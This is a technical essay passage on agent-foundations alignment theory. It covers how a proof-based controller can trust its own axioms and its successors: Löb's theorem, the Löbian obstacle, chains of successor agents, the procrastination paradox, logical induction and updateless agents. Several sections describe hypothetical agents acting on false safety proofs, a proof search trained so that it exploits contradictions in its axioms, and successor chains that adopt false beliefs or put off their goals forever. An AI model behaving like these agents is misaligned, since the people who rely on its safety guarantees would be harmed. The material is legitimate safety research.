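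This explains the thesis well, but it would not persuade a doubter. T proves the statement about each m even if T is inconsistent, so all the trust comes from the axiom that allows the step from these individual statements to the claim about all m. Someone who doubts Con(T) has a reason to reject that axiom for T.

The philosopher Walter Dean has questioned whether the commitment exists. Someone may accept a theory because of a view about numbers that supports that theory and nothing stronger. A finitist, for example, might accept PRA and have no reason to go further. Brauer replies that the finitist cannot describe PRA in a way that lets her recognise it as the theory she accepts. She accepts each of its principles in turn, but she would have to go beyond finitism to survey them all. If so, Brauer can defend the thesis, but only for people who can say which theory they accept. The tank's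 designers can do that, since they programmed the axioms into the controller.

### Halbach's overthinking objection

If the thesis is right, accepting a reasonable theory T might commit someone to a contradiction after enough rounds of reflection. Halbach calls this the overthinking objection. Anyone who accepts T would then have to check T and every theory that reflecting on it leads to.

PA + ¬Con(PA) becomes inconsistent when its own consistency statement is added, but Halbach does not count this theory as reasonable because it is false if PA is consistent. His better example is PA with a predicate "true" and natural axioms such as "a negation is true exactly when the negated sentence is not". This theory has no false arithmetical theorems. One can add the axiom that everything the theory proves is true, then do the same for the enlarged theory, and so on. The arithmetical theorems are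 still true at every finite stage. But the theory that combines all the finite stages is ω-inconsistent, and adding the same axiom once more makes it inconsistent.

The cause might be that this predicate applies to sentences that themselves contain "true". Halbach therefore gives a second example, a theory with an endless series of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences whose truth predicates all come later in the series. This theory's arithmetical theorems are also true, but the theory is inconsistent with its own uniform reflection principle.

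He admits that a defender could call both theories unreasonable, and asks what makes a theory unreasonable. He suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion" that arises when people sketch an informal proof that their theory is sound, forget that the proof used extra assumptions about truth, and conclude that the theory's soundness was implicit all along.

This is a good objection to a commitment to full soundness, but it does not affect a commitment limited to Con(T). Both of Halbach's theories are consistent, so their consistency statements are true. Both also remain consistent when one adds any true sentences of arithmetic, because the truth axioms used in any one proof can be satisfied over the standard numbers. Someone could therefore keep adding consistency statements to either theory without reaching a contradiction. The problem comes from the stronger axioms about "true", which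 the guarantee for Π1 goals does not need.

Halbach also refuses to restrict the thesis to consistent systems. He argues that a person must be able to check for herself whether a system meets any such restriction, and she cannot check consistency. So someone can be committed to Con(T) even when Con(T) is false.

### A belief kept outside the logic

Some people who work on agent foundations have proposed that the agent already has the belief it needs, just not as a theorem. The soundness of T concerns how T's symbols relate to the world, which T cannot express. An agent that acts on T-proofs takes their conclusions to be true of its surroundings. On this view, it can treat another agent's T-proofs the same way, so it does not need to prove that T is sound.

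The critics mainly object that the proposal does not specify what the agent does differently. If the extra belief changes nothing in the tank controller's program, everything Löb's theorem implies about the controller still holds. If the belief is added as an axiom, the result is a stronger theory, T plus "T is sound". An agent that uses this theory can trust agents that use T, but not agents that use the stronger theory, such as copies of itself.

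A defender can answer that all the agents hold the stronger theory but act only on proofs in T. This design is workable, but the agents can't use the stronger theory's extra theorems to choose actions. The critics seem right that the design works entirely because of the rule for acting.

The proposal describes the designers better than the controller. The designers believe something about T that appears nowhere in the program, and the controller is safe only if that belief is true.

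### What the assumption adds

A result presented at the FORC conference in 2026 shows how much someone gains by trusting a system. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider a system that examines programs and answers "always halts", "doesn't always halt" or "don't know". The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, trusted if people assume it is accurate, and a human-level reasoner if it can solve every case for which a person has a provably correct solution. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system has all three properties.

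The proof uses a program called the Gödel program. Its input is a program P and a record of A's steps while examining P. If the record is genuine and ends in the answer "always halts", the Gödel program runs P on this same input and then returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it stops immediately.

If A is accurate, the Gödel program always halts, because it runs P only when P always halts. People who trust A can therefore prove that the Gödel program always halts, but an accurate A can never output that answer. If it did, someone could give the Gödel program its own code and the record of that answer. The program would then run itself on the same input over and over and never halt, so A's answer would be false.

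The gap between the person and A comes entirely from the assumption that A is accurate. If A works by searching for T-proofs, T can usually prove the conditional "if A is accurate, the Gödel program always halts" as easily as a person can. The person also assumes that A is accurate, and Panigrahy and Sharan count the result as a proof. If A is not accurate, her conclusion rests on a false premise. The tank's owner is in the same position when she assumes Con(T) and concludes that the controller will never perform the harmful action h. Engineers could give A the assumption as a new axiom, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the improved system would have its own Gödel program.

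They prove the same for never entering a harmful state, provided that A always halts and never enters one itself. In a version with a time limit, a program queries A about whether the program will halt within N steps, and halts only if the answer is no. An accurate A cannot return that answer in much less than N steps, since the program would then halt in time. Someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program doesn't halt within N steps, even if N is a trillion, instead of running it for that long.

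The gap remains even if A can answer in probabilities. Suppose that A always halts and its stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones. People who assume this can prove that a particular program halts with probability at least 0.99, even though A always answers "don't know" about it.

### Why a self-proof is no evidence

If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(T). So a proof of Con(T) in T gives a doubter no reason to believe that T is consistent. If T contains enough arithmetic, such a proof shows that T is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For Willard's weaker systems, it is no evidence either way.

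Chow, in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, argues without appealing to Gödel's theorems that people have to accept some principle without proof, because any consistency proof assumes something and a doubter can always ask for a proof of that too. Artemov's reply is that a theory's proof of its own consistency counts if one understands its argument, but this also requires already accepting the principles used in that argument.

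The useful question is whether a proof of Con(T) starts from something the owner finds more convincing than Con(T).

### Proofs that PA is consistent

The simplest proof that PA is consistent produces a model, a structure in which all the axioms are true. The natural numbers satisfy every axiom of PA, and no structure satisfies a contradiction, so PA is consistent. Chow notes that this argument needs much less than ZFC. But it assumes that every sentence of arithmetic is definitely true or false of the numbers, however many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in it. In a 2010 lecture, Fields Medalist Vladimir Voevodsky doubted this assumption because no computation can decide in general whether such a sentence is true. He said he seriously suspected that someone would find a contradiction in PA.

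Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof avoids the assumption. In Chow's presentation, it relies on a fact about lists of brackets. The simplest is the empty list, ( ). Every other list has items that are themselves such lists, with no item larger than the one before it. The larger of two lists is the one with the larger item at the first place where they differ, or the longer one if it merely continues the other. The lists ( ), (( )), (( ),( )) and so on behave like 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ((( ))) is larger than all of them. Logicians know the lists built this way as the ordinals below ε0.

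The proof then has four steps:

1. Assign one of these lists to every PA-proof.
2. Give a procedure that turns any PA-proof of a contradiction into another one with a smaller list.
3. If PA had a proof of a contradiction, repeating the procedure would produce lists that get smaller forever.
4. No program can produce such a sequence, so PA has no proof of a contradiction.

PRA can carry out all of this except the claim in step 4. Simple cases are easy to see. After ((( ))), the next list down must contain only empty lists. If it contains a million of them, the sequence can continue for at most a million more steps. A similar argument works for lists with more levels of brackets, one level at a time. PA can prove the claim for any fixed number of levels. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove the claim for all levels at once, since it would then prove Con(PA).

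Gentzen's proof is not circular, though people sometimes say it is. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of Con(PA) in any part of PA, but PRA plus the claim about lists is not a part of PA. It does not contain PA either, because it lacks most of PA's induction axioms. Gentzen replaced induction for arbitrarily complicated properties with one statement about programs that print lists.

This helps someone who is uneasy about complicated properties, but only if they find the claim about lists clear. Voevodsky complained that Gentzen treated that claim as self-evident. Chow replies that Gentzen argued for it by induction, in a way that mathematicians would accept anywhere else, and that rejecting such arguments would also mean rejecting much of ordinary mathematics. He cites a result that Harvey Friedman has announced but not formally published, that a contradiction in PA would yield one in a weak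 system plus a familiar principle of analysis. The principle is that any bounded infinite sequence of fractions has an infinite subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together.

If T is PA, the owner can use Gentzen's proof to remove Con(PA) from the guarantee. PRA plus the claim about lists proves outright that the controller performs only safe actions. She still has to accept the claim about lists, but she can examine it directly. ZFC has no comparable proof, since its known consistency proofs use still stronger assumptions about infinite sets.

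Treating mathematics as a game with meaningless symbols does not avoid the problem. Chow imagines a strict formalist who can check proofs but draws no conclusions from them. He has no conclusive reason to expect a search for positive whole numbers with a² = 2b² to fail, although mathematicians have long known that there are none. A proof that a tank will not overflow would also give him no conclusive reason to expect that it won't.

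### The record of inconsistent systems

Respected logicians have proposed inconsistent systems. In 1893 Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a work meant to derive arithmetic from logic. One of his axioms implied that for every property there is a collection of exactly the things that have it. This leads to a contradiction in a few lines, but the problem went unnoticed for nine years, until Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege in 1902 about the property of being a collection that is not a member of itself. The collection of everything with that property is a member of itself exactly if it is not.

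In 1967 William Reinhardt suggested a new kind of infinite number, now called a Reinhardt cardinal. It requires a map from the universe of all sets into itself that moves some sets but preserves every statement of set theory. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen published a proof that ZFC rules out such a map. His proof uses the axiom of choice, so it doesn't settle whether Reinhardt cardinals are consistent with set theory without that axiom.

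Type theories are alternatives to set theory, and several proof-checking programs use them. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types, which belonged to itself, and Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction. Martin-Löf's manuscript included an argument that every computation in the theory ends, which would imply that the theory is consistent. But the argument informally relied on a type of all types, the same assumption that made the theory inconsistent.

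There have also been false alarms. In 2011 Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, announced that PA, and even a small fragment of PRA, was inconsistent. Chow reports that Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and that Nelson withdrew the claim but still called the consistency of PA "an open problem".

In all three real cases, the contradiction came from a new and very general principle, and experts found it within ten years. PA and ZFC have been in use for about a century, and no one has found a contradiction in either, though some people have actively looked for one. This is good evidence that they are consistent, but it is hard to quantify because nobody has a representative sample of theories from which to calculate a failure rate.

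The record is also less reassuring for designers who add their own axioms about pumps and valves. Those axioms are new, and perhaps ten people have read them, so Frege's system is a closer comparison than PA.

A mechanical search is also a harsher test of a theory than ordinary mathematical use. A mathematician who derived 2 + 2 = 5 from Frege's axioms would look for the mistake, but the controller would treat an equally absurd proof of Safe(h) like any other proof and perform h.

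### Putting a number on Con(T)

Suppose the owner's credence in Con(T), meaning the probability she gives it, is 0.999, and she has no other doubts about the system. If T is consistent, the chance of an unsafe action is 0. If T is inconsistent, it is at most 1. So her overall chance of an unsafe action is at most

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001.

If a controller has an unlimited search and h on its list, the risk is exactly 0.001, because it will eventually perform h if T is inconsistent. Capping proof length or scrapping the tank after thirty years lowers the risk.

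Other doubts add to the bound. If there is also a 0.01 chance that the model of the tank is wrong, the bound rises to 0.011, and only a small part of it comes from the logical risk.

Running many controllers does not spread the logical risk. If 10,000 tanks use the same T, the expected number of eventual floods is up to 10, but the actual number will not be close to 10. Most likely none will flood (probability 0.999), but if T is inconsistent (probability 0.001), every controller with an unlimited search eventually floods its tank. An insurer that treated the tanks as independent would badly underestimate the chance of losing all of them.

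A safe operating record reduces the risk only to the extent that an inconsistent T would have caused trouble by now. Suppose the owner's initial credence that T is inconsistent is 0.01, and she thinks an inconsistent T would give the controller an even chance of doing something unsafe in its first year. After a safe year, her credence that T is inconsistent should be 0.005/0.995, or about 0.005. If she thinks any contradiction would take centuries to find, the safe year should hardly change her credence.

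### Learning that T has no short contradiction

Ordinary probability theory gives little guidance about how a reasoner should arrive at a credence in Con(T). If T is inconsistent, a finite computation shows it, and a perfectly coherent reasoner would already give Con(T) probability 0. But real reasoners need credences before they have finished the computation.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a theory of this in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a program that each day assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language. Each probability acts as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. By definition, no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

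"Logical Induction" proves that if a theory T is consistent, then for any computable function f, the inductor's day-n probability for "T has no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The function can grow so fast that on day 1,000 the statement concerns proofs far too long to write down. Roughly, the proof treats the probability as the price of a bet on the statement. If that price kept falling well below 1, a strategy could buy the bet each time. Each bet would eventually pay, because a finite check confirms each statement, so the strategy would make unlimited profits, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

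An inductor that learns from the theorems of PA comes to assign probability near 1 to each bounded consistency statement in turn. But if PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), the probability the inductor assigns to Con(PA) converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

A controller with a cap on proof length needs only a bounded consistency statement. However, the theorem assumes that T is consistent, and it gives no day by which the probability will be high. If the shortest contradiction in T has 10^30 symbols, an inductor may behave for a very long time just as it would for a consistent theory. It will eventually recognise the inconsistency, but the theorem gives no date for this either. So logical induction shows that good reasoning from experience can produce confidence in bounded consistency, but it does not supply the owner's 0.999.

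A checkable proof that T has no contradiction shorter than a given bound would be better evidence than a long absence of contradictions, if the proof used only a theory weaker than T. For PA, Chow reports a conjecture that the length of such proofs grows faster than any fixed power of the bound. If the conjecture is true, any proof the owner could check would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof.

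### Why an inconsistent theory need not fail soon

No computable function of the length of a theory's axioms gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest contradiction in every inconsistent theory. For any program p, we can add the axiom "p never halts" to basic arithmetic. The new theory is inconsistent if p halts, because running p refutes the axiom, and consistent otherwise, because the axiom is true. A computable limit would therefore let a program decide whether p halts by checking every string up to that length for a contradiction, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every p.

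A theory with a few lines of axioms can be inconsistent without anyone ever reaching a contradiction. The controller's literal search through all strings is so slow that it would be safe in practice, but it would also find no useful proofs.

A useful controller needs a cleverer proof search, which may also find a contradiction sooner. If designers train the search to find safety proofs quickly, the training will favour searches that exploit any contradiction in the axioms, because a single contradiction yields a proof of Safe(a) for every action. Years of safe operation with a weak search are therefore poor evidence that the same theory will be safe with a stronger search.

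Chow expects that if someone found a contradiction in PA, mathematicians would analyse it and adopt another system, but the controller would have acted on the contradiction by then. Designers can also have the controller search for contradictions and shut down when it finds one, but this helps only if it finds the contradiction before it finds a false safety proof.

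## Chains of successor agents: what happens when each trusts the next

A controller that can rewrite its own software or build a successor has to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet. It can rely on them only if its own theory proves that any action the successor's theory proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove this about itself if any of the available actions is harmful. In the simplest design, each successor therefore has to use a weaker theory than its parent, and the line of successors ends after finitely many steps.

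In an infinite sequence of theories, each can prove that the next is consistent, and all of them can be sound. Agents using such theories can pass on a goal of the form "this never happens" forever. There are also infinite sequences with a stronger form of trust, in which each theory proves that all of the next one's theorems are true. None of the theories in such a sequence is sound, although all of them may be consistent.

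### Why trust runs out

Suppose the tank controller is considering an upgrade to a version that searches faster but follows the same rule, performing an action b only when it finds a proof of Safe(b) in its own theory T′. Before installing it, the old version must find a T-proof that doing so is safe, which requires T to prove "if T′ proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)" for every b on the list. The proof has to cover every b because the old version can't work out in advance what the new one will do. If it could, it would have little need for the faster search.

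If T′ is T itself, Löb's theorem rules this out for the harmful action h, so a consistent T never approves the upgrade. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The requirement looks even stranger for an agent that maximises expected utility. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted program that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only with a valid proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If the agent's theory proved that all such proofs by a successor with the same theory were reliable, then by Löb's theorem it would also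 prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, so the default would have to be the worst policy available.

The obvious remedy, giving each parent a stronger theory than its successor, works for only a finite number of rewrites. Level 0 is ZFC, and level 1 adds, for every formula φ, the axiom "if ZFC proves φ, then φ". Level 2 adds the same axioms about level 1, and so on. An agent at level 7 can approve a successor at level 6, which can approve one at level 5. After seven rewrites the agent is at level 0 and can't approve another successor this way.

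Starting at a higher level only delays the end of the chain. Combining all the finite levels gives a single theory that proves each of them consistent, but an agent using that theory still has to pick a level for its successor, say level 1,000,000, after which only a million rewrites remain. The designers also have to assume more to trust the higher levels. Fallenstein and Soares derive the consistency of every level from ZFC plus the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove one exists.

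### Theories that each trust the next

The line of successors would never have to stop if there were an endless sequence of theories T0, T1, T2 and so on, each of which trusted the next. The simplest attempt is to let each theory in the sequence be PA plus, for every φ, "if the next theory proves φ, then φ". This looks circular, since each definition refers to the next one and there is no last one to start from. Stiennon, in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, writes up a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Benja Fallenstein, that the definition does pick out exactly one sequence, up to equivalence. Unfortunately, every theory in it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem gives a direct proof:

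1. Let χ be the sentence "every theory in the sequence proves 0=1".
2. Suppose PA proves χ. Each theory contains PA, so it proves that the next theory proves 0=1. It also trusts the next theory, so it proves 0=1 itself. Hence χ is true.
3. PA can carry out step 2, so PA proves "if PA proves χ, then χ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves χ.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repair makes the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Their theory T–n is PA plus, for every φ, the axiom

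ψ(n) → (if T–(n+1) proves φ, then φ).

If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and each theory can prove its own case by a finite check. For example, T–5000 can prove that the number 5,000 codes no contradiction, and so it trusts T–5001 completely. But PA does not prove ψ(n) for all n at once, because that would prove Con(ZF). The argument that defeated the simpler sequence required PA to prove that every theory trusts the next, so it fails here.

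The proof that these theories are consistent is a neat use of Gödel's theorem:

1. Work inside ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction.
2. A computation refutes ψ(n), so the extra axioms of T–n have no force, and T–n proves exactly what PA proves.
3. T–(n−1) is then PA plus the claim that PA's theorems are true, T–(n−2) adds the same claim about that theory, and so on up to T–0. ZF proves that all these theories are true of the standard numbers, so it proves that T–0 is consistent.
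4. ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, T–0 is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T–0 is inconsistent, ZF is consistent".
5. Now step outside ZF and suppose that T–0 really is inconsistent. ZF can verify the contradiction, so by step 4 it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

So if ZF is consistent, T–0 is too. T–0 proves Con(T–1), and a consistent theory's Π1 theorems are true, so T–1 is also consistent. The same argument then shows that T–2 is consistent, and so on through the sequence.

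MIRI's researchers probably didn't realise how old the idea was. In *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) credit Albert Visser with a sequence of this kind from 1988. Their own proof of his result uses almost the same condition on ZF.

### A false belief about the last successor

Every theory in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof uses Löb's theorem as before, with χ now standing for "every T–n proves ¬Con(ZF)".

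Suppose PA proves χ. Then T–n proves that T–(n+1) proves ¬Con(ZF). If ψ(n) holds, T–n trusts T–(n+1), and ¬Con(ZF) follows. If ψ(n) fails, n codes a contradiction in ZF, and ¬Con(ZF) follows. Either way T–n proves ¬Con(ZF), so χ is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves χ outright.

If ZF is consistent, all these theories are therefore in the same position as PA + ¬Con(PA). They are consistent but not 1-consistent.

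An agent that uses T–0 believes that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. At that number the theory would be no stronger than PA, and the agent using it would have no special reason to trust its successor. So the agent that uses T–0 believes that its line of trusted successors will end, even though it can check that the line doesn't end at successor 5,000 or at any other specific successor.

The false belief is harmless for the tank, but it would lead any of these agents to start a pump that stops only when a program finds a contradiction in ZF.

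### The button that everyone leaves to the next agent

A cleverer condition than ψ(n) would not help. Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves that the next one is sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. A sound theory has the standard numbers as a model, so none of these theories is sound. (The sequence has to be one that arithmetic can define, which is no restriction for agents, since an agent must be able to write its successor's axioms into a program.)

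Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave it to its successor, which will face the same choice. The agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Either way the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it now. Every successor reasons the same way, and no agent ever presses the button.

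We can turn this story into a proof of the theorem for any sequence of theories that a program can list. In the proof, agent i uses the theory Ti and presses the button unless Ti proves that a later agent presses it.

1. Either agent i+1 presses the button or it doesn't. If it doesn't, T(i+1) proves that some agent after i+1 presses it.
2. If T(i+1) is sound, what it proves is true. So in both cases some agent after i presses the button.
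3. Ti proves that T(i+1) is sound, so Ti can carry out steps 1 and 2. It therefore proves that some agent after i presses the button, and agent i leaves the button alone.
4. This holds for every i. Nobody presses the button, and each theory has proved something false.

An agent that uses ZFC and cannot trust its successor does better here. It fails to prove that its successor will press the button, so it presses the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox in ZFC, and that any way around the obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

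Some people find it hard to worry about a failure that takes infinitely many steps. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out that someone will press the button if the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a countdown that its successors must respect. A deadline has the same effect, because if someone must press the button by step 1,000, the agent at that step has nobody to leave it to. Discounting also works. If a press at step t is worth 0.9^t, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves that waiting is just as good.

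The mistake happens at the first step, when the first agent acts on a false theorem that has a short proof. Its theory would be just as untrustworthy about other questions. The paradox therefore works better as a quick test for unsoundness than as a prediction of what agents will do over infinite time.

### Sound theories that trust less

In 2013 Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a sequence that avoids false theorems by asking for less trust. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives the construction. Let ψ(n) now say that n codes no contradiction in ZFC, and let Un be PA plus the single axiom

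ψ(n) → Con(U(n+1)).

As before, each theory can check ψ(n) for its own n, so Un proves Con(U(n+1)). The earlier consistency proof carries over with ZFC in place of ZF. This time Un is also sound, because its axioms are those of PA plus the extra axiom, which is true because U(n+1) is consistent.

The argument that T–0 refutes Con(ZF) does not apply here, because it requires each theory to infer ¬Con(ZF), a Σ1 sentence, from the fact that the next theory proves it. Un proves only that U(n+1) is consistent, which guarantees that U(n+1)'s Π1 theorems are true but not that its Σ1 theorems are.

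Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with discovering such sequences earlier, in answer to a question from Haim Gaifman.

With these theories, tank controllers can build successors forever. Each one proves that if its successor finds a proof of Safe(b), then b is safe. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a suitable goal. This goal is Π1 if a finite computation can determine whether the world still exists at time t.

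PRA proves that if ZFC is consistent, every controller in the chain performs only safe actions. A contradiction in any Un would give one in the theory before it, and so on back to U0 and then ZFC. A weaker assumption is enough in a variant that Fallenstein describes, where the theories refer to contradictions in U0 instead of ZFC. Their consistency then follows from the consistency of PA, PA + Con(PA), and each later finite stage, where every stage adds the consistency statement of the one before.

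The successors still get weaker, because Un proves everything that U(n+1) proves and also Con(U(n+1)), which U(n+1) cannot prove. But the loss is small by one standard measure, the proof-theoretic ordinal. For PA this is ε0, the ordinal Gentzen used in his consistency proof. The ordinals of the successive theories never increase, and ordinals can't decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same one. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have PA's ordinal from the start.

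No agent in the chain can prove in PA that the arrangement will last, because PA does not prove the general statement "for every n, Un proves Con(U(n+1))", although each instance is true. Łełyk and Walsh state that the theories in any listable sequence cannot all be consistent if PA proves that each one proves the consistency of the next.

Fallenstein and Soares show that the method also covers comparisons of total utility over an infinite future, provided that later steps count for less and a program can compute the utilities. As with the Gödel machine's discounted rewards, a finite calculation can then refute any false claim that an action is at least as good as the default, so such claims are Π1. For example, if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first five steps are enough to reveal a shortfall of 0.1, because later steps can add at most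 1/32. Agents in a Christiano–Fallenstein chain can therefore trust their successors' proofs of such comparisons.

### How much trust a sound sequence allows

There are degrees of trust between believing that the next theory is consistent and believing that everything it proves is true. One is trust in the theory's 1-consistency. A stronger one is trust in its 2-consistency, which means that all its Σ2 theorems are true. In earlier work, Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh showed that a program can list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves the 1-consistency of the next, but that no program can list such a sequence if 1-consistency is replaced by 2-consistency.

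| What each theory proves about the next | How reliable the theories can be | Goals for which each agent trusts the next |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | All sound | The water never reaches the rim |
| It is 1-consistent | All 1-consistent | Also: the lift eventually answers every call |
| It is 2-consistent, or fully sound | Consistent, but none 2-consistent | Also: from some step on, the level stays below 100 |

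The results don't contradict each other, because "trusts the next" means different things in them. Christiano and Fallenstein's theories are sound because they prove so little about each other. Visser's theories, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, prove that their successors are fully sound, and as a result they have false theorems.

The button example shows why it is too much for each theory to trust that the next is 2-consistent. An agent presses the button when there is no proof of a certain kind, which is a Π1 condition, so "some later agent presses the button" is a Σ2 sentence. The argument assumed only that each theory trusts the next about Σ2 sentences, and it showed that each theory then proves a false one.

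1-consistency is enough if the agents can read only a limited amount of proof. Suppose agent i reads proofs of up to (i + 1) million symbols and presses the button if none of them shows that a later agent will. A computation can now check whether a given agent presses the button, so "some later agent presses the button" is Σ1. In a sequence of 1-consistent theories that trust each other to this extent, every theory proves this sentence, and the sentence is true. So some later agent does press the button, which means it didn't find the proof that would have let it wait. The proofs of trust in such a sequence must therefore repeatedly be too long for the agents to read, so the existence of the sequence is much less useful to engineers than it sounds.

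Łełyk and Walsh ask what happens if the sequence need not be one that a program can list. Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov had each raised the question for sequences that a program could compute with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a given program halts. For 2-consistency, the answer depends on how one describes the sequence. Suppose a formula describes the sequence, and each theory must prove the 2-consistency of the next theory as the formula describes it. No such sequence exists if the formula gives, for each n, a program that prints the nth theory's axioms, but one does exist if the formula instead directly defines which sentences are axioms of which theory. The difference arises because a theory can correctly identify the next member of a sequence that a program can list, but cannot always do so for more complicated sequences.

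This is a negative result for agents in either case, because a parent has to install a particular list of axioms in its successor and has no oracle for choosing the list.

### One theory with a countdown

MIRI's researchers also developed an approach called parametric polymorphism, in which every agent in the chain uses the same theory. The theory, Tκ, is PA with an extra symbol κ for an unspecified number, plus an axiom for every formula φ(κ):

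if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent that reasons in Tκ can trust proofs in Tκ, but each use of this trust lowers κ by one. The term "polymorphism" comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works unchanged on many types of data, just as one proof here is meant to work for every value of κ.

Suppose each tank controller acts only on a Tκ-proof that the water will stay below the rim for the next κ steps. A controller must decide whether to approve a successor that uses the same theory and rule and takes over after one step. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is larger, whatever the successor proves is true with κ − 1 in place of κ, so the tank is safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. Adding the step before the handover gives κ steps. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because Tκ proves that it is consistent if κ > 0, but does not prove that κ > 0.

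The approach needs more than consistency, even for a goal such as keeping the water below the rim. Suppose the designers start from PA + ¬Con(PA) instead of PA. The theory is still consistent, but it proves that Tκ is inconsistent. Since κ > 0 would imply that Tκ is consistent, the theory also proves that κ = 0. "The tank is safe for the next 0 steps" is trivially true of every action, so the controller performs h and floods the building.

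The approach works when it starts from PA, provided PA is sound. With κ = 0, the extra axioms are trivially true. If the axioms are true with κ = n, then so is everything Tκ proves, which makes the axioms true with κ = n + 1. By induction, every theorem of Tκ holds for every standard value of κ. Tκ therefore doesn't help the procrastinating agents, because it can't prove "someone presses the button within the next κ steps", which is false when κ is 0.

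### Agents that compare expected utilities

An agent that doesn't act on proofs can compare the expected utility of leaving its successor alone with that of changing it, so its theory doesn't need to prove "if my successor proves φ, then φ". Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that they do, under certain assumptions. In that paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version when it has the chance.

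Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its current observation. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects its utility, because for any policy that includes self-modification, an equally good policy produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything at once never has to trust a later decision.

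A more realistic version chooses one response at a time, so the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives a 90% probability to choosing red on the other occasion, red is worth $4.50 and green $1, so it chooses red and would then have a good reason to rewrite itself.

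For agents of this second type, their main theorem makes five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Forcing a later response has the same expected utility as behaving identically now, without the modification, and then giving that response anyway.
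- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that its later self will choose by the same rule, though it need not know what the choice will be.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that its later self's best action is also the best one in combination with its own best action now.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** If the agent knows only that its later self will pick the action that is best in combination with its own, it expects at least as much utility as it would if it knew which action that was.

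Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Forcing a later response is worth no more than the best pair of actions, one now and one later. By the last assumption, the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later choice open. The assumptions about coordination and the decision procedure imply that its later self will make the choice it needs.

Faith in joint argmax plays much of the role that "if my successor proves φ, then φ" played for the logical agents. Demski and colleagues call this assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They also admit that the proof relies heavily on the agent's ability to assign probabilities to its own probabilities. Christiano and others proposed a framework for doing this in 2013, but nobody could run it on a real computer, and according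 to Fallenstein and Soares it is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based systems.

The post on reflective oracles describes a similar failure. Its oracle answers questions about the probable behaviour of programs that can consult the oracle. Each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it. The oracle can, without contradiction, give probability 1 every time while no agent ever presses the button.

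The five assumptions don't seem to exclude such agents. The agents don't want to modify themselves, because each is certain that a later one will press the button and none cares when.

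## Ranking theories by consistency strength, and what the ranking says about risk

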